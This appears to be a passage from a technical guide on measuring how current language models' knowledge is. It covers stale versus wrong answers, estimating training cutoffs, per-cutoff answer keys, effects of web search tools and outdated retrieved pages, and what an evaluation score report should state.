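| Gemma 3 27B, August 2024 | 22% | 35% | 64% |

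With these keys, a later cutoff does not guarantee better results. GPT-5-mini did better in free text than Gemma 3 27B, although GPT-5-mini's training data ended three months earlier. Across all models and sources, accuracy on changed facts was 12 to 51% in free text and 53 to 76% in multiple choice. Between 23 and 54% of the free-text answers were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than completely wrong ones.

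The researchers then looked at the questions to which a model had given an outdated answer in free text. In multiple choice, the models picked the current answer to 45% of these questions for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the WHO reports. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the new facts but often failed to recall them without a cue.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model guessing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time. Cloud companies also tend to raise their limits over time, so a model could often find the current answer by choosing the largest number. The same strategy would work for house prices in a city where they usually rise. A free-text question that names the year is a better test of whether a model has learned a yearly figure.

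Some of evolveQA's outdated answers may also still be true. If a service gains a second way to look up users, an answer that gives only the first is incomplete but not false. With yearly figures, a new value always replaces the old one as the latest. On questions of that type, when old answers were among the options, some models' multiple-choice accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than on the whole benchmark.

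The set of questions also depends on the cutoff. Models with the earliest cutoff answered 717 questions and those with the latest answered 922, because more facts had changed by the later date. A closer comparison of two models would use only the questions that both answered and score each model against its own answer key.

For yearly figures, an evaluator can build such keys without a language model. A short script can select the latest figure published before each cutoff from a table that lists only each figure and its first answerable date. Leaving out figures published in the last few months before a cutoff is sensible, since older figures may still outnumber them in the training text.

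If each training cutoff has its own answer key, a model can score 100% while giving users figures that are three years old. Anyone who publishes such a score should call it a measure of learning and state the cutoff next to it.

### Estimating a cutoff

A separate answer key is also only as reliable as the training cutoff it is based on. Some developers do not publish a cutoff, and asking the model is a poor substitute. Pęzik and colleagues compared developers' cutoff dates with the dates the models stated and with the drops detected in the models' scores on LLMLagBench, their set of dated news questions.

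| Model | Developer's date | Model's own statement | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
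| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

The method needs only a model's replies, so it works for commercial models:

1. Ask about seven news questions for each week of the period, and tell the model to write "I don't know" if it lacks the answer.
2. Have a second model grade each reply from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the stored answer.
3. Put the grades in order of the events' dates and look for sudden drops.
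4. Count refusals separately.

For the third step, Pęzik and colleagues used a standard algorithm called PELT, which divides the timeline into segments so that the grades within each one are as similar as possible. Every extra division carries a penalty, which prevents the algorithm from marking each random dip as a cutoff. Unlike a test for a single end date, PELT can find several drops in one model's grades.

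Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may reflect two stages of training, such as a large first stage followed by lighter updates. However, 12 of their 35 models had their first drop in February 2023, and the training schedules of the nine companies behind them are unlikely to have coincided by chance. The companies may have used the same collection of web text, or the questions about later events may have been harder. The last drop is therefore the better estimate of the cutoff, and an earlier drop is a reason to check whether the model knows less about the period between the two.

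A few correct answers about events after a model's supposed cutoff do not prove that its training data ends later. One Polish model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, through guesses or grading errors. LLMLagBench's question set, as of October 2025, is too old to test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which would need questions about events in 2026.

One date may not describe a model's knowledge of every subject either, as the conflicting estimates for Llama 3.3 70B showed. Yearly house prices give only one point per year, which is too few to find the drop, but monthly prices for 20 regions would provide 20 questions a month. Running the test twice, once allowing refusals and once telling the model to guess, helps show whether refusals alone caused the drop.

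### Separating stale answers from other errors

Like the Norwegian law benchmark, *ViAdminShift* stores the old answer to nearly every question whose answer changed, so a program can separate stale replies from other errors. It also helps show whether a model missed Vietnam's 2025 reform or learned about it and still gave the old answer.

In the short-answer tests, a program sorts replies by whether they name only the new province, only the old one, both or neither. The researchers also repeat each question with a phrase that mentions the reform. They count a model as having information about the reform if it then names only the new province at least half the time. Only 20 of the 67 models passed this check, so a better prompt would not have produced current answers from most of the others.

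The benchmark also includes places the reform did not change, as controls. Seven small models without information about the reform correctly answered 73 to 91% of the questions about these places. Where both the province and the local unit had changed, they answered 0 to 1% correctly, and 88 to 95% of their replies matched the situation before the reform. The control results therefore suggest that the models could handle the language and format. They are less useful as evidence of geographical knowledge, because a model could often answer a control question by repeating a name from it.

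Controls can also reveal a harmful side effect of a prompt. When the question included a date after the reform, two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, began assigning unchanged places to neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on those places fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. Without the controls, adding the date would have seemed only to improve accuracy.

Replies that contain both the outdated and the current answer need a separate scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces, the old one first, in 96% of replies to one set of questions when reasoning was on and the system prompt included today's date. A program that reads only the first name would mark nearly all of these replies as outdated. The same could happen with a reply such as "The median was £230,000 in 2024 and £240,000 in 2025."

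An evaluator still has to add controls to a benchmark of yearly figures, although the question records described earlier already hold the values from other years. Few figures stay the same from year to year, so the best controls are dated questions that use the same statistical table but ask about years well before every model's cutoff. A model that fails on 2019 house prices as well as the latest ones probably has a general weakness with house prices. To check whether a model has learned the latest figure, the evaluator can ask for it again with the year in the question.

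### The 2024 house price under three cutoffs

The US Census Bureau's median prices for new houses show how the keys differ. The Bureau first published the 2024 figure in January 2025 and the 2025 figure in February 2026. The table uses the latest versions given earlier and assumes a test in December 2026.

| | Cutoff June 2024 | Cutoff June 2025 | Cutoff June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest yearly figure before the cutoff | $428,600 (2023) | $420,300 (2024) | $415,000 (2025) |
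| Key for "What was the median in 2024?" | $420,300, but not yet public at the cutoff | $420,300 | $420,300 |
| Key for "What is the latest yearly median?", testing today's knowledge | $415,000 | $415,000 | $415,000 |
| Key for the same question, testing learning | $428,600 | $420,300 | $415,000 |
| A reply of $420,300 to that question, testing today's knowledge | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| The same reply, testing learning | Later than the cutoff | Correct | Stale |

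In the last row, the same reply has three labels. For the model with the 2024 cutoff, $420,300 is either a lucky guess or a sign that its training data run later than the developer states. One such reply is weak evidence, but if there are many, the evaluator should check the cutoff again.

An evaluator comparing how well models learned from their training data should leave out the dated question in the second row for the model with the 2024 cutoff. The question can stay in a test of current knowledge, but the report should distinguish a reply of "I don't know" from one that gives the 2023 price as the 2024 price, because the second is more likely to mislead a user.

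The simplest fair way to compare what these three models have learned is to test them on a fixed set of the kind described earlier, here limited to questions about 2023 or earlier.

### Models with web search

A model that can search the web can find figures published after its training cutoff. Its score with search depends on the search tool and on how well the model reads the results, so scores with and without search belong in separate tables. Running the same questions with and without search shows how much search adds to the score.

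Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, did this with 144 questions from three benchmarks, including 49 from FreshQA. The table shows two of their models with different search tools.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
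| Anthropic's search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 gained 21.5 percentage points with OpenAI's own search tool but scored lower with every other tool than with no search. Qwen improved with every tool. With only 144 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4's best and worst tools is far too large to be explained that way. A score labelled only "with search" therefore omits a major part of the system, the search tool used.

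#### Giving the date

The prompt should state today's date, because a model may otherwise search for the wrong year. For two of the three question sets, Hu and colleagues told models to answer as of a given year and to read words such as "latest" as referring to that year. A full date is better for figures that change within a year. The date should be in the question itself, because in *ViAdminShift* the same date often had less effect when it was in a system prompt.

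Offering the model a tool that looks up the date is a poor substitute. With reasoning off, five of the six models in *ViAdminShift* never used such a tool. The sixth used it on 29% of the questions and still gave the old province every time.

Some services also add a date without telling the evaluator. On one reseller's service, GPT-5.5 correctly stated the current date in all seven checks, although the researchers had not supplied it. Before describing a test as undated, an evaluator should ask the model for today's date through the same service.

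#### Stale pages beside current ones

Even a good search can return last year's figure along with this year's. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied this with questions based on changes to Wikipedia articles and a small search engine that held both old and current versions. When the engine ranked by relevance alone, its top five results included an outdated document for 88% of the questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent pages reduced the outdated share to 50%, but also reduced the current share to 70%.

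The researchers deliberately stored old versions of pages, so the real web may contain fewer outdated pages on a given subject than their collection does. The result still shows a difficulty with yearly figures. Last year's page about house prices has nearly the same words as this year's, so a search based on relevance is unlikely to rank it much lower.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how models use the results. They gave each model four passages, one of which had the current answer. In one version the other three were irrelevant, and in the other version an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

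| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the models answered that they were unsure. They made these mistakes even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage and included an instruction to prefer the newest information. Accuracy also depended on the order of the passages. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came last.

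These models are old, and newer ones seem to cope better with passages that are merely outdated. In a controlled test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the right documents and 64.6% with outdated ones added. Other kinds of misleading page did more damage:

- With pages on the same subject that did not fit the question, accuracy fell to 55.6%.
- With false pages and old pages carrying new dates as well, it fell to 43.1%.
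- When the researchers also hid the pages' web addresses, it fell to 34.0%.

The first group resembles a common problem with house prices, where a page about existing homes or one month's sales can seem to answer a question about new houses over a whole year. The relabelled pages are probably similar to property articles that get a new date but keep last year's price. The false pages were artificial, so the two lowest scores may exaggerate the problem in an ordinary search.

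#### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

To find out why a model with search gave a wrong answer, Hu and colleagues first checked whether it had found the necessary information. They then gave it only the right documents and asked again. If it answered correctly, they added the other pages from its search and asked once more. If it then failed, those pages had misled it.

For GPT-5.4, 89% of the analysed failures involved a problem after the search, and 28% a problem with the search itself. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23%. Some failures had both problems. The percentages and significance tests correspond to only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a better search tool would not fix most of these errors.

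The analysis excluded replies that lost points because of a faulty answer key or grader. Most faults in the answer key came from changes in the facts, and in 76% of the faulty cases the answer itself had changed. Outdated keys are a particular risk in tests that allow search, because models often find the current figure.

An evaluator can repeat this diagnosis only with a log of the search. The log should include the date and time, the model's queries, and saved copies of the pages it received, in order.

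### What a score report should state

The example is an invented test of current knowledge, taken without web search. A report on a model with search should include its own copy of the table.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | What the model can tell a user today |
| Questions | Release 3: 200 undated questions about the latest yearly house prices, plus 100 dated control questions |
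| First answerable dates | January to March 2026; controls, before 2021 |
| As-of date of the key | 1 December 2026 |
| Model and test date | Full model name and version, reasoning setting; tested on 3 December 2026 |
| Developer's cutoff | June 2026, described as the end of reliable knowledge |
| Measured cutoff | March 2026, from monthly house prices |
| Questions left out because of the cutoff | None; a test of learning would give the number and the rule |
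| Prompt | Full text, with today's date at the start of the question; the model may decline |
| Web search | Off; otherwise the tool, the search date and where to find the saved pages |
| Grading | A script with a set range for each figure; a person checks replies with more than one figure |
| Results | 82 current, 64 stale, 31 otherwise wrong, 23 declined |
| Controls | 88 of 100 correct |
| Score and margin | 41%, plus or minus 7 percentage points |
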